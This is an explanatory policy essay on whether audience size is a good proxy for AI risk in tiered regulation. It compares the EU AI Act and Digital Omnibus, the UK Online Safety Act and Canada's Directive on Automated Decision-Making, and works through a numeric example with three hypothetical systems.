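# Is Audience a Good Proxy for AI Risk in Tiered Governance Schemes?

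## What does it mean to use audience as a proxy for risk?

Laws, government directives and company policies usually sort artificial intelligence systems into tiers, categories that fix in advance how much scrutiny a system receives. Few regulators would spend as much effort on a spam filter as on a program that scores claims for housing benefit, even if the two run on similar software. Scrutiny can mean testing, paperwork, an outside audit or an outright ban. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) bases its tiers on expected harm, which combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be, and attaches precautions to each tier. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) counts four tiers in the EU's AI Act, from prohibited practices down to minimal risk.

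Each scheme also needs a trigger, which is the fact about a system, its use or its developer that determines the tier. The trigger is often a threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a set value and applies more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. For example, US banking law imposes heavier supervision on banks with $250 billion or more in assets.

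Harm itself would be the most accurate trigger for regulation, but Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, point out that regulators can measure it only after it can no longer be undone. A rule against large or irreversible damage therefore needs a measure that is available beforehand. Regulators could try to estimate each system's risk directly, but Heim and Koessler think this is extremely hard to do well for a technology with so little history and so many uses. The alternative is a proxy, an easily observed quantity that stands in for one that is hard to observe. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call a model's capabilities an imperfect proxy for risk, and training compute (the amount of calculation used to build the model) a very imperfect one. They still think compute is worth using because it is easy to measure.

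Audience is another proxy of this kind, and a more intuitive one. A chatbot that anyone can open seems riskier than a tool that six clerks use.

### Four meanings of "audience"

"Audience" can refer to four different facts about a system. One is who may use it. China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They exclude companies, universities and other bodies that research, develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. A laboratory that uses a model only internally is therefore not covered, even if the same model would be covered when offered to the public.

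Audience can also be measured by the number of users. Newer Chinese rules on chatbots and other human-like services took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Science and Technology Daily's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026). Providers must carry out a safety assessment before launch and again on reaching 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) considers both access and user numbers, covering generative AI systems that are publicly accessible in the state and have more than 1,000,000 monthly visitors or users. Its first requirements, on labelling AI-generated content, became operative on 2 August 2026, as Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) reports.

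"Audience" can also mean the people a system addresses, who may not be the people operating it. For example, one clerk at a housing association might run a program that writes letters to 10,000 tenants.

Finally, there are the people the output affects. *Appendix A* of the AI risk guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, separates end users from affected individuals and communities, who "do not necessarily interact with the deployed system". For example, if a caseworker's software flags someone's benefit claim for fraud, that person may never hear of the software.

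The term "audience" is best reserved for the people who can use a system or whom it addresses directly. Reach is the size of that audience, usually a count of registered or monthly users. Affected people are those who bear the consequences of the output, whether or not they ever see the system. The tenant with a letter is in both groups, while the flagged claimant is only an affected person. Decision impact is how much the output changes a decision about someone's rights, money, safety or opportunities, and it can be very high even when a system has a single user.

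### Uses without a public

Some uses have almost no audience by their nature. Internal deployment means that only the organisation that built an AI system uses it, for its everyday work. For example, a software firm might build an assistant to summarise its own meetings. Research use means using a system to study, test or discover something. Examples include a biology student using a model to sort photographs of cells and testers trying to make a new chatbot leak private data.

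In enabling use, the system helps prepare, build or run something else that then affects people. For example, a recruiter uses a model to cut 400 applications to ten. A manager interviews those ten applicants, and the other 390 never learn that a model screened their applications.

These uses overlap. When an AI company's engineers let an unreleased model write code for the next product, that is both an internal deployment and an enabling use. A trigger based on audience does not distinguish such cases from the meeting assistant, because each has a modest number of users, all of them staff.

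### Why regulators use it anyway

Audience is easy to observe. Anyone with a browser can check whether a chatbot is open to the public, and companies already count their users. Heim and Koessler compare eleven possible metrics for regulating general-purpose models (models that can do a wide range of tasks), and they rate the number of users as both easy to measure and hard to circumvent. Decision impact is harder to check from outside, because it depends on what a caseworker or manager does with the output. This difficulty matters when firms assess themselves. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns that a New York AI rule may have lost much of its effect because firms could decide for themselves whether it covered them.

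A developer knows before launch who will have access to a model, but learns only afterwards how many people use it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* calls this the problem of determination time: if a developer crosses the threshold after the model is on the market, a regulator can hardly require it to have handled the training data carefully. The Chinese rules on human-like services address this by requiring an assessment both before launch and once the number of users is known. In Britain, the Online Safety Act gives the largest online services extra duties, but the regulator usually has to wait to apply them. Ofcom's *FAQs* (2026) explain that an established service must first keep its average number of UK users above the threshold for at least six months.

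Strangers may also misuse a system. An employer can train its staff, monitor how they use a tool and dismiss them, but the operator of a public website knows little about its users. A larger user base is more likely to include someone who means harm, so Heim and Koessler accept that user numbers track misuse to some extent. They expect a weaker link, or none, with misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its makers did not intend, and with the theft of a model before its release.

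Rare mistakes also happen more often when more people use a system. A mistake that occurs once in 10,000 conversations may never affect an office of fifty people, but it happens about a hundred times a day in a service with a million daily conversations.

Regulators use audience as a proxy for risk partly out of legal habit. Product-safety law developed around goods that manufacturers sell, such as toys and machines, and it imposes duties when a product goes on sale. Lawmakers have applied the same pattern to AI. *Bounding the Black Box* notes that the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to pass a conformity assessment before they enter the market. This type of law can be an awkward fit for a system that its maker never sells, however much that system does.

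### Misses and false alarms

Using a proxy can lead to a miss, where a dangerous system lands in a low tier, or a false alarm, where a harmless one lands in a high tier. Lowering the threshold for the high tier reduces misses but increases false alarms. The two errors are seldom equally harmful. Caputo and colleagues recommend safety buffers, margins that keep borderline systems out of a lower tier, with larger margins for more severe tiers.

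One real example is the British scheme, in which Ofcom's *Register of categorised services* has three categories. Their thresholds are 3, 7 or 34 million monthly UK users, and most apply only in combination with features such as a content recommender. The register includes YouTube and TikTok. It also includes ChatGPT's search function, in the category for search engines with more than 7 million users.

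Wikipedia was nearly a false alarm, a low-risk service placed in the top category because of its large audience. In *Wikimedia Foundation v Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology*, Mr Justice Johnson (2025) recorded unchallenged evidence that about 26 million people in the UK use the encyclopaedia each month. Its host, the Wikimedia Foundation, received 664 takedown requests in 2024 and had to comply with four. That year, TikTok took down 63,723 of the 375,899 items reported to it as illegal. To avoid the top category, the foundation considered turning away roughly three quarters of Wikipedia's British readers, which would have shrunk the audience without making any article safer. Ofcom eventually put Wikipedia on a list of "emerging" services, which carries no extra duties.

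At the other end of the scale is an online suicide forum that reports link to more than 130 deaths in the UK. No suicide forum is on the register, and even the category with the lowest threshold requires more than 3 million monthly UK users. In May, Ofcom (2026) fined the forum's provider £950,000 for breaking the basic duties on illegal content, which apply to every service covered by the Act, whatever its tier.

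Whether this counts as a miss depends on what a tier is for. According to Johnson's judgment, a minister objected to the top category because "small but risky services are not covered", and officials answered that its aim was to capture services with significant influence over public discourse. Reach is a large part of that influence, so for that aim it is hardly a proxy. But when the government set the 3-million-user category, it had to consider the risk of harm to individuals from illegal content, and by that standard the forum's absence is a miss. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggests choosing the threshold that matches the purpose of the rule. The British case shows why, since the same user count can suit one aim and fail another within a single statute.

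### A worked example

Three imaginary systems make the problem easier to see. All the numbers are invented, and each covers one year.

| System | Users | What can go wrong | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Museum chatbot | 1,000,000 visitors | Each user has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error costing 10 euros | 1,000 euros |
| Coding agent | 500 staff | A 0.1% chance of an outage costing 1 billion euros | 1 million euros |
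| Benefit-scoring tool | 50 staff | Of 200,000 claimants, 1% lose 2,000 euros each | 4 million euros |

The chatbot makes about 100 errors at 10 euros each, for a total of about 1,000 euros. The scoring tool costs 2,000 claimants 2,000 euros each, or 4 million euros in total. The coding agent, a program that writes and runs software on its own, has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing 1 billion euros of damage in a given year, so its expected harm is 1 million euros. The chatbot has the most users, followed by the agent and then the scoring tool, but the ranking by expected harm is the reverse.

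No choice of threshold fixes this. A threshold of 100,000 users puts only the chatbot in the top tier, which is one false alarm and two misses. Lowering it to 100 adds the coding agent but still leaves out the scoring tool, which does the most harm. A threshold low enough to include the scoring tool puts all three systems in the top tier, so the scheme no longer distinguishes between them.

Averages make the coding agent look less risky, because a small chance of losing a billion euros can have the same average as a sure loss of 1 million. A regulator who cares most about catastrophe might rank by the worst case instead. The agent would then come first, the scoring tool second (400 million euros if every claimant lost out), and the chatbot last (10 million if every visitor met an error). This ranking also differs from the ranking by number of users.

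Total harm equals the number of users times the expected harm per user. Ranking systems by number of users therefore gives the same order as ranking them by total harm if harm per user is the same for every system, or if it varies much less than the number of users does. In the example, it varies far more. The chatbot has 20,000 times as many users as the scoring tool, but the tool's expected harm per user is 80 million times the chatbot's (80,000 euros compared with a tenth of a cent).

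Counting affected people instead of users raises the scoring tool's figure from 50 to 200,000, but that is still only a fifth of the chatbot's. On average, a museum visitor stands to lose a tenth of a cent and a claimant 20 euros, so the headcount is misleading unless one also considers the decision impact.

Changing two facts would make the order by harm match the order by users. Suppose the chatbot gives medical advice rather than opening hours, and an error costs 20,000 euros instead of 10. Its expected harm becomes 2 million euros. Suppose also that the benefit office checks every score by hand and catches nine in ten mistakes before any payments stop. The scoring tool's expected harm falls to 400,000 euros, below the coding agent's unchanged 1 million. Neither change affects the number of users. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that harm arises from how models,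 people and institutions interact, and is not a property of any one component. In the benefit office, the clerk who checks the scores matters most, but a count of users includes that clerk as just one more user.

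## How far do the EU AI Act's tiers depend on audience?

Under the EU's AI Act, the hypothetical benefit-scoring tool with 50 users would be in a higher tier than the museum chatbot with a million, because the tier depends on what a system was built to do, regardless of how many people use it. Audience does matter in the Act's rules on chatbots and in some of its rules on very capable models.

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists four risk tiers for AI systems: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or no risk. General-purpose models have a separate scheme. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note on the law's timetable, the EU regulates systems by the risks they pose and models by their capabilities.

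| Tier | Trigger | Role of audience |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | A listed practice, such as social scoring | None |
| High-risk systems (Article 6, Annexes I and III) | Intended purpose | None |
| Transparency duties (Article 50) | Mainly direct interaction with people, or synthetic content | Decisive for chatbots, with no minimum number |
| Models with systemic risk (Article 51, Annex XIII) | Capabilities, presumed above a compute threshold | User numbers can support a designation |

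### Purpose decides the upper tiers

Article 5 now bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The bans apply no matter how few people operate the system. One of the nine restricts how police use live biometric identification, such as facial recognition, in publicly accessible spaces. The public in this case are the people affected by the system, because the cameras scan them, and the audience is the handful of officers who use it.

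The newest ban covers AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The Digital Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), added the ban when it amended the Act in July. Lawmakers gave the "widespread use" of such systems as one reason for the ban, but reach is not part of the legal test. A company breaks the ban if it markets a system that is meant to make this material, or one that foreseeably and reproducibly makes it and lacks adequate safeguards.

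An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. First, it is high-risk if it is a product covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside conformity assessment. The Commission's page gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example. Second, it can be high-risk under Annex III, which names eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

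Within those eight areas, only listed uses can make a system high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), "the only relevant determinant" is whether the system's intended purpose includes a listed use. The intended purpose is the use that the provider (usually the developer) describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The provider has to assess this purpose before the system goes on sale or into use, when it has no users yet.

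The system does not have to be for sale either. The Act's definition of "putting into service" covers supplying a system "for own use" (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act). A benefits agency that writes its own scoring program is therefore a provider and has the duties of one. This removes much of the difficulty that product-safety law has with systems nobody sells, although the Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research.

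The European Commission treats an assistant as high-risk if the provider's documents present it as suited to almost any task and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes that use.

Some entries in Annex III do depend on the operator's role, but not on how many people can use the system. The entry on benefits, for example, covers only public authorities and those acting on their behalf. An accounting firm that uses AI to meet its legal duty to detect money laundering acts on its own behalf, so its system is not high-risk under the law-enforcement entries.

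Job-matching software shows how far the Act's tiers can depart from an audience-based scheme. An employment agency's tool that ranks candidates for its caseworkers is high-risk. On the European Commission's reading, a tool that ranks vacancies for jobseekers and shares the results only with them falls outside Annex III. The tool open to any jobseeker is therefore in a lower tier than the one only staff see.

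Scale does matter when the Commission considers adding a use to Annex III, because Article 7 requires it to weigh how widely such systems are used and whether they could harm many people. Once a use is on the list, the number of people a system affects doesn't change whether it is classified as high-risk.

### Chatbots, large models and platforms

Article 50 requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Its duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* (Piñeiro, 2026) reports that the Commission had issued guidelines on them about two weeks earlier.

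Under this rule, audience is hardly a proxy for risk at all. Only people talking to a machine can mistake it for a person, so the rule protects exactly the people the system addresses. It applies however few users a system has and whether or not the public can access it, so a chatbot for six clerks is covered in the same way as one for six million customers.

Other parts of Article 50 cover people outside the audience. For example, organisations that use emotion recognition must inform the people exposed to it, who may never have used the system themselves. But a claimant whose file a program has flagged for fraud has not interacted with the program, and Article 50 does not help that person. Article 26(11) does, by requiring organisations that use an Annex III high-risk system in decisions about people to tell those people so.

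The Act classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities". Article 51 presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a model using seven criteria in Annex XIII. Five describe the model: its size, training data, training compute, input and output types, and test performance. The other two concern audience. One is the model's reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. The other is the number of registered end-users, for which the Act sets no threshold.

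User numbers can therefore help bring a model into the top tier, but a model can also qualify on compute alone, even if it has only a few hundred business customers. Whether the tier covers a model that its developer never releases is a separate legal question.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, depends on audience far more than the AI Act does. The Commission designates a platform or search engine as "very large" when its average monthly users in the EU reach 45 million, about a tenth of the population. Unlike most of the British thresholds, this one isn't combined with other criteria. If the AI Act had used the same threshold, the museum chatbot, the coding agent and the scoring tool would all be in the bottom tier.

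The Digital Omnibus now links the two laws by making the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, the sole supervisor of providers whose AI systems form part of a very large platform or search engine. The European Union justified this partly by the platforms' "reach, impact and potential to cause complex and large societal harms". The change affects who enforces the AI Act but not its tiers, so a recipe chatbot inside a very large platform still has only the transparency duties.

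### The Article 6(3) filter, step by step

A system with an Annex III purpose is not always high-risk. Article 6(3) contains what the Commission calls a filter, which lets a provider take its system out of the tier if the system does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The filter does not apply to the product-safety route.

The provider should first check for profiling, because a system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability, finances or performance at work. Grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling. The rule protects staff as well as the public. A tool that looks for inconsistencies in a firm's hiring decisions could normally use the filter, but not if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

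If there is no profiling, the system must meet at least one of four conditions. The examples below follow the Commission's draft guidelines.

| Condition | Would pass | Would fail |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" |
| (b) Improving the result of finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed report | Proposing a substantially different solution |
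| (c) Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Comparing completed eligibility checks for quality control | Inferring criteria from old decisions and proposing a new assessment |
| (d) Preparatory task | Giving a caseworker references to the relevant law | Recommending an outcome in the case |

Condition (d) matters most for enabling uses, because it covers work that comes before someone assesses a case, such as indexing, searching and linking files. The European Commission looks at the task's role in the process and how close the task is to the final human decision. General background information can count as preparation, but a specific recommendation or evaluation cannot.

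The provider must then record its reasoning before the system goes on the market or into use. The record must describe the system's purpose, explain why Annex III would otherwise apply, name the condition the system meets and show that it does no profiling. The provider must also register the system in an EU database. After that, neither the provider nor the organisation using the system has any of the high-risk duties.

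No regulator approves the exemption in advance, which invites the same problem as the New York rule that let firms decide for themselves whether it covered them. The Act has two remedies. Registration creates a record, and national authorities can re-examine a classification, order corrections and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. Both remedies depend on an authority having the time and a reason to investigate.

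### What the draft guidelines add

In its draft, published on 19 May 2026, the Commission proposes reading the four conditions narrowly because the filter is an exception to rules that protect fundamental rights. But the draft requires no further test of overall risk, so a system that meets one condition may leave the tier even though "certain risks might remain".

Checking every score by hand, as in the worked example, would not lower the scoring tool's tier, because the checks do not change what the tool is for. The Commission treats human oversight as a requirement that high-risk systems must meet anyway. A provider may cite human involvement only to show that the system's task is procedural or preparatory, or that the system improves finished work.

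This position is somewhat less accurate, since a careful check does reduce harm, but nobody can tell from a product's documentation how careful the checks will be. The Commission gives the example of a tool that rates job applicants as low, medium or high risk. A person formally reviews each file, but in high-volume hiring the employer may have excluded the "high risk" candidates before that review.

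A provider might also try to divide a high-risk system into parts that look harmless on their own. One module could extract a claimant's income, a second could compare it with tax records, and a third could sort the files into two piles. If their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual, the Commission treats them as a single system, and none of them is exempt. The same applies to AI agents that pass work to one another. A separable component that does not feed into the decision can still qualify for the exemption.

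All of this is provisional. *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (Duball, 2026) reports that the draft came after the Commission missed an initial deadline in February. Businesses had until 23 July to comment, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), which warned that the filter could be narrower than many providers expect. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports in *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* that the Commission intends to adopt the final text by the end of the year, but it does not appear to have done so by early December. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act.

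### Two tools that only staff use

The first example is a program that scores benefit claims for signs of fraud. Only caseworkers see the score, and they investigate every claim the program flags. The European Commission classes such a system as high-risk, because a flag can lead to extra scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal. The filter is very unlikely to exempt it, because a score for how likely a particular person is to cheat evaluates that person's reliability or behaviour, which is profiling. Similar benefit systems have caused scandals, and here a trigger based on purpose works much better than a user count.

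The Commission does not regard tax remission as a public benefit, even when it supports people financially. This entry in Annex III would therefore not apply if the same office ran the same program on claims for tax relief, although a wrongly flagged household could lose just as much money.

The second tool organises CVs by recognising the information in each application and filing it in an internal database that recruiters can search. Recruitment is on the Annex III list, so the tool starts out as high-risk, but the Commission would exempt it because its function is limited and does not materially affect who gets the job. The draft describes the tool's function as a narrow procedural task, which is condition (a), but cites condition (d), on preparatory tasks, though either condition would exempt the tool.

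The software would become high-risk again if its function changed slightly so that it scored applicants, ranked them or produced a shortlist, even if recruiters could overrule it. The two tools therefore fall into different tiers because their outputs serve different functions, although their audiences are similar.

### Where an enabling use could slip through

The draft's distinction between organising and selecting is less clear in practice. The Commission would class a tool as high-risk if it takes a recruiter's criteria, searches for matching profiles and generates a shortlist. But a recruiter who searches the exempt CV database for "five years' experience" and reads the first ten results has also made a shortlist. If the software misread the dates on eight of 400 CVs, those eight applicants might never appear in the search, even though no one had decided to reject them.

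Summaries raise a similar difficulty. The Commission would exempt a system that summarises medical reports for a caseworker who decides on healthcare benefits, provided that the caseworker reviews the relevant information in the reports. If the review is thorough, the summary saves little time, but otherwise someone may be denied the benefit because the summary omitted a symptom. The exemption depends on human review that no one has yet observed, which fits poorly with the Commission's view that a provider cannot escape the tier simply by requiring human involvement.

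High-risk uses of general-purpose assistants can be hard to detect. A recruiter might paste 400 CVs into an assistant and ask for the best ten, even though all the vendor's documents clearly exclude hiring. Under Article 25, whoever changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk can take on the provider's duties. The law may therefore cover the recruiter's employer, and the European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on such cases. But the employer may not realise that it has become a provider, and an authority that searches the database for the system will find nothing.

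Software that writes other software could fall outside the high-risk tier more completely. A general coding assistant is not intended for any use listed in Annex III. If a benefits office uses one to write an ordinary program with fixed eligibility rules, the program may not count as an AI system under the Act, which covers only systems that infer how to generate their outputs. A mistake in the rules could then stop thousands of payments even though no high-risk system was involved.

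The Act more clearly misses the coding agent in the worked example, because writing and running a firm's software is not in itself a listed use, however serious an outage would be. The agent would be high-risk only if it served a listed role, such as a safety component of critical infrastructure. Classifying systems by purpose covers the scoring tool, which a threshold of 100,000 users would miss, but both approaches leave out the agent.

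### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Union blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The standards bodies had missed two deadlines in 2025, and the first harmonised standard appeared only in October 2026, according to the European Parliament.

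The ban on non-consensual sexual images and child abuse material took effect on 2 December 2026. Providers whose synthetic content generators were on the market before August had until the same day to comply with the rules on marking that content.

The Omnibus also narrowed the product-safety route. AI that only assists users, improves performance or adds convenience no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The new wording refers to a component's function and the consequences of its failure, and the number of users is still irrelevant.

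The Commission proposed abolishing the duty to register exempted systems, but the Council and Parliament both restored it, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. The final law keeps the duty and shortens the form. Providers must still name the condition they rely on for the exemption, but they no longer have to summarise their grounds for it or list the member states where the system is available. They must also keep the full assessment and provide it to authorities on request. A rejected job applicant could therefore find out that a CV organiser is exempt, and under which condition, but could not read the provider's reasoning in the database.

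The postponement has temporarily made the Act more dependent on audience. From August 2026 to December 2027, the transparency duties apply but the Annex III duties do not. During that period, visitors must be told that the museum chatbot is a machine, while no high-risk duties apply to the benefit-scoring tool.

Older systems have even longer to comply. The high-risk rules will apply to a system already in use only if its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A benefits office that introduced a fraud score in 2025 could run it until August 2030 without meeting those rules. A private employer's CV-ranking tool from the same year has no final deadline, and the vendor can keep selling new copies as long as the design stays the same.

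## How do governments separate internal tools from public-facing ones?

Governments also make rules for the AI that their own departments use. Canada's rules are a good test of using audience to decide when rules apply, because they first covered only services to the public, and the government later extended them to decisions about its own staff.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* took effect in April 2019. It is binding on federal departments but is not a law. It covers systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020 and use to make administrative decisions, or related assessments, about clients. An administrative decision, such as refusing a benefit, is one that an official makes under legal powers and that affects someone's rights, privileges or interests.

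### Why Canada stopped exempting decisions about staff

At first the directive applied only to external services, such as passports and employment insurance. It covered programs that helped decide who received unemployment benefits, but not programs that helped decide who got a job at the benefits office.

The case for ending this exemption came from the directive's third review. *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, a staff consultation paper by Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, cited media reports about a campaign to diversify the senior ranks of the public service. Automated systems had shortlisted candidates using behavioural assessments and matched them with vacancies. Ministers' offices, academics and journalists had already objected that the directive did not protect public servants.

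Part of the argument against the exemption was that the directive rests on administrative law, which requires fair procedure whenever an official's decision affects someone's rights or interests. Decisions about recruitment, staffing and pay can have that effect, so the exemption was hard to reconcile with the directive's purpose.

The other part concerned error and bias. Bitar and colleagues cited Amazon's experimental hiring system, which was trained on a decade of résumés, mostly from men, and marked down those from women. They doubted that having a manager make the final decision would solve the problem, because people tend to treat a computer's output as objective. They also noted that New York City, Illinois and Maryland had begun to regulate AI in hiring.

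The reviewers wanted the directive to apply based on whether a decision affects someone's rights, rather than on who receives a service. They still expected most services that one department runs for another, such as email or data centres, to stay outside it, because these seldom involve decisions about individual employees.

They also found that the word "recommend" in the scope clause had misled departments into thinking that minor contributions to a decision did not count. The clause was meant to cover any system that could influence a decision, even a program that only recognises text in a client's documents.

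The government accepted the main proposal. From 25 April 2023, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) extended the directive to internal services, including hiring, performance management and the security screening of employees. New systems had six months to adjust, and existing ones had a year.

A wider scope does not guarantee that departments comply. When Bitar and colleagues wrote their paper, departments had published only five of the assessments the directive requires. The researchers suggested several reasons: the directive applied only to newer systems, the pandemic had diverted staff, and some departments may not have known about the rules.

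### What is in scope now

The June 2025 edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* states that the directive protects individuals both inside and outside government. Its examples include several pairs of similar tools where the directive covers one but not the other.

| Tool | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Recommends a course of action to officers | Directs clients to government websites |
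| Sorting of applications | By complexity, using criteria the machine defined | By age or province, under rules set in legislation |
| Summary | Client information, for an officer deciding eligibility | An unclassified news article, for colleagues |

The chatbot that any member of the public can open is out of scope and the one that only officers see is in scope, which is the opposite of what an audience trigger would produce.

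The directive also covers more of the preparation for a decision than the EU's AI Act does, and it has no equivalent of the Act's exemption for preparatory tasks. A Canadian system counts as partly automating a decision if it gives an officer a score, a summary or other information during the process, even if the officer then decides alone. The recruiter's tool that cuts 400 applications to ten would be covered in a Canadian department, since the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat lists résumé screening as an example.

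The system does not have to be AI either. A program with fixed rules is covered if those rules replace or assist human judgment. It is not covered if it only automates a calculation or applies a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18. This leaves a gap, because a programmer can also get a simple calculation wrong, and the error would affect every client whose payment depends on it.

Some gaps depend on the institution rather than the tool. The directive does not cover the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects federal taxes, because of the law that governs the agency. It also excludes the Canadian Armed Forces, although it covers the civilian defence department. National security systems are also exempt, but the Secretariat advises departments that use them for administrative decisions to follow as many of the requirements as they can.

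### How the assessment scores a system

Once a system is in scope, its tier depends on a questionnaire. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about the measures a department has taken to reduce it. The department answers them itself, when it starts designing the system and again before putting it into use, and must publish the final result.

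| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project, including reasons for automation | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Type of decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact on people, the economy and the environment | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **Total** | **65** | **169** |

The points add up to a raw impact score. The mitigation questions carry up to 77 points, for measures such as consulting the people affected, keeping an audit trail and offering an appeal. A department may deduct 15% from its raw score only if it earns at least 80% of these points. The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the level: up to 25% is Level I, 26 to 50% is Level II, 51 to 75% is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV.

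Suppose a benefit-scoring tool has a raw score of 90, or 53%, which puts it in Level III. If its department earns 61 mitigation points, just under 80%, the tool stays in Level III. One more point, for a better audit trail or a further consultation, would let the department deduct 15% from the raw score, lowering it to 76.5, or 45%, which is Level II.

The weights also give the impact area only 52 of the 169 points, even though it covers rights, health, economic interests and how easily a decision can be reversed. A system with the worst possible answers there and no points elsewhere would score 31% and land in Level II. Few real systems would score this way, because a tool that makes serious decisions usually handles personal data, which adds points in other areas. Still, the level measures how risky the whole project looks, not just how much harm its decisions can do.

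Uncertainty also lowers the score, because the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to choose the option with the fewest points when they do not know the answer to a question. Under a safety buffer like the one Caputo and colleagues recommend, an unknown would instead be a reason for caution.

The descriptions of the six risk areas do not mention the number of users. That number matters only later, when a department decides how often to repeat the assessment. The Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for systems that handle high volumes or affect many clients, but the depth of scrutiny depends on the impact of the system's decisions.

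### What each level requires

The levels range from Level I, for decisions with brief, reversible effects, to Level IV, for decisions with permanent effects. In the directive's 2023 text, the main requirements increase with the level.

| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
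| Notice to clients | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description | Notice and a published description |
| Final decision | System may decide | System may decide | A human decides | A human decides |
| Explanation | General, published | To each client refused | To each client refused | To each client refused |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with checks on completion |
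| Approval | None | None | Head of department | Treasury Board |

Every system, even one at Level I, needs a published assessment, tests for unintended bias, monitoring of its results and a way for clients to challenge a decision.

The requirements increase most from Level II to Level III, where a human must make the final decision and the head of the department must approve the system. In the example above, the extra mitigation point would remove both requirements. A department could therefore use one set of safeguards to avoid another, although the human decision may be a weaker safeguard than it appears if people defer to computers, as the reviewers fear.

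### Why systems under test stay outside

The directive applies only to systems in production. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat says that applying its requirements to experiments would burden researchers and discourage departments from exploring new technology. Rules on privacy, security and ethics still apply to experiments.

A system counts as being in production if it affects real clients. A fraud model that runs only on sample data is out of scope, but a pilot of the same model is in scope if its scores contribute to decisions about even a few actual claimants, whatever the department calls it.

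This boundary makes sense for a rule about administrative decisions, since a model that isn't used to make decisions can't cause unfair ones. It works less well for harm that doesn't result from a decision. An experimental agent with access to a department's live network could delete or leak records while its developers were still testing it, and the directive would not apply.

### What the fourth review changed

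The next review ran from summer 2024 into 2025. The resulting updates came out in June 2025, according to *Responsible AI in the Canadian Federal public service* (Macdonald, 2025), a presentation by the Secretariat official in charge of responsible AI. According to Button's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*, a vendor's newsletter, systems from before that date had until 24 June 2026 to comply.

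The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) kept decision impact as the trigger and proposed changes to make it work better. These included tests for infringements of human rights, records of complaints and of cases where staff overrule the system, and a signed compliance report for each system. The review also proposed a list of unacceptable uses, such as police action based solely on a predicted probability of crime. Like the EU's prohibitions, the list would apply no matter how few people operated the system.

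The assessment has since grown from 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions to 65 and 41, and it now covers how well a system performs for clients with different personal characteristics. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) listed Agents of Parliament, such as the Auditor General and the Privacy Commissioner, as excluded bodies, but the 2025 edition no longer does.

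The exclusion for research became more explicit. The 2023 text excluded only systems "operating in test environments". The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed also excluding systems used solely for research and experimentation, and the 2025 guide has the same exclusions.

### How much government AI is internal?

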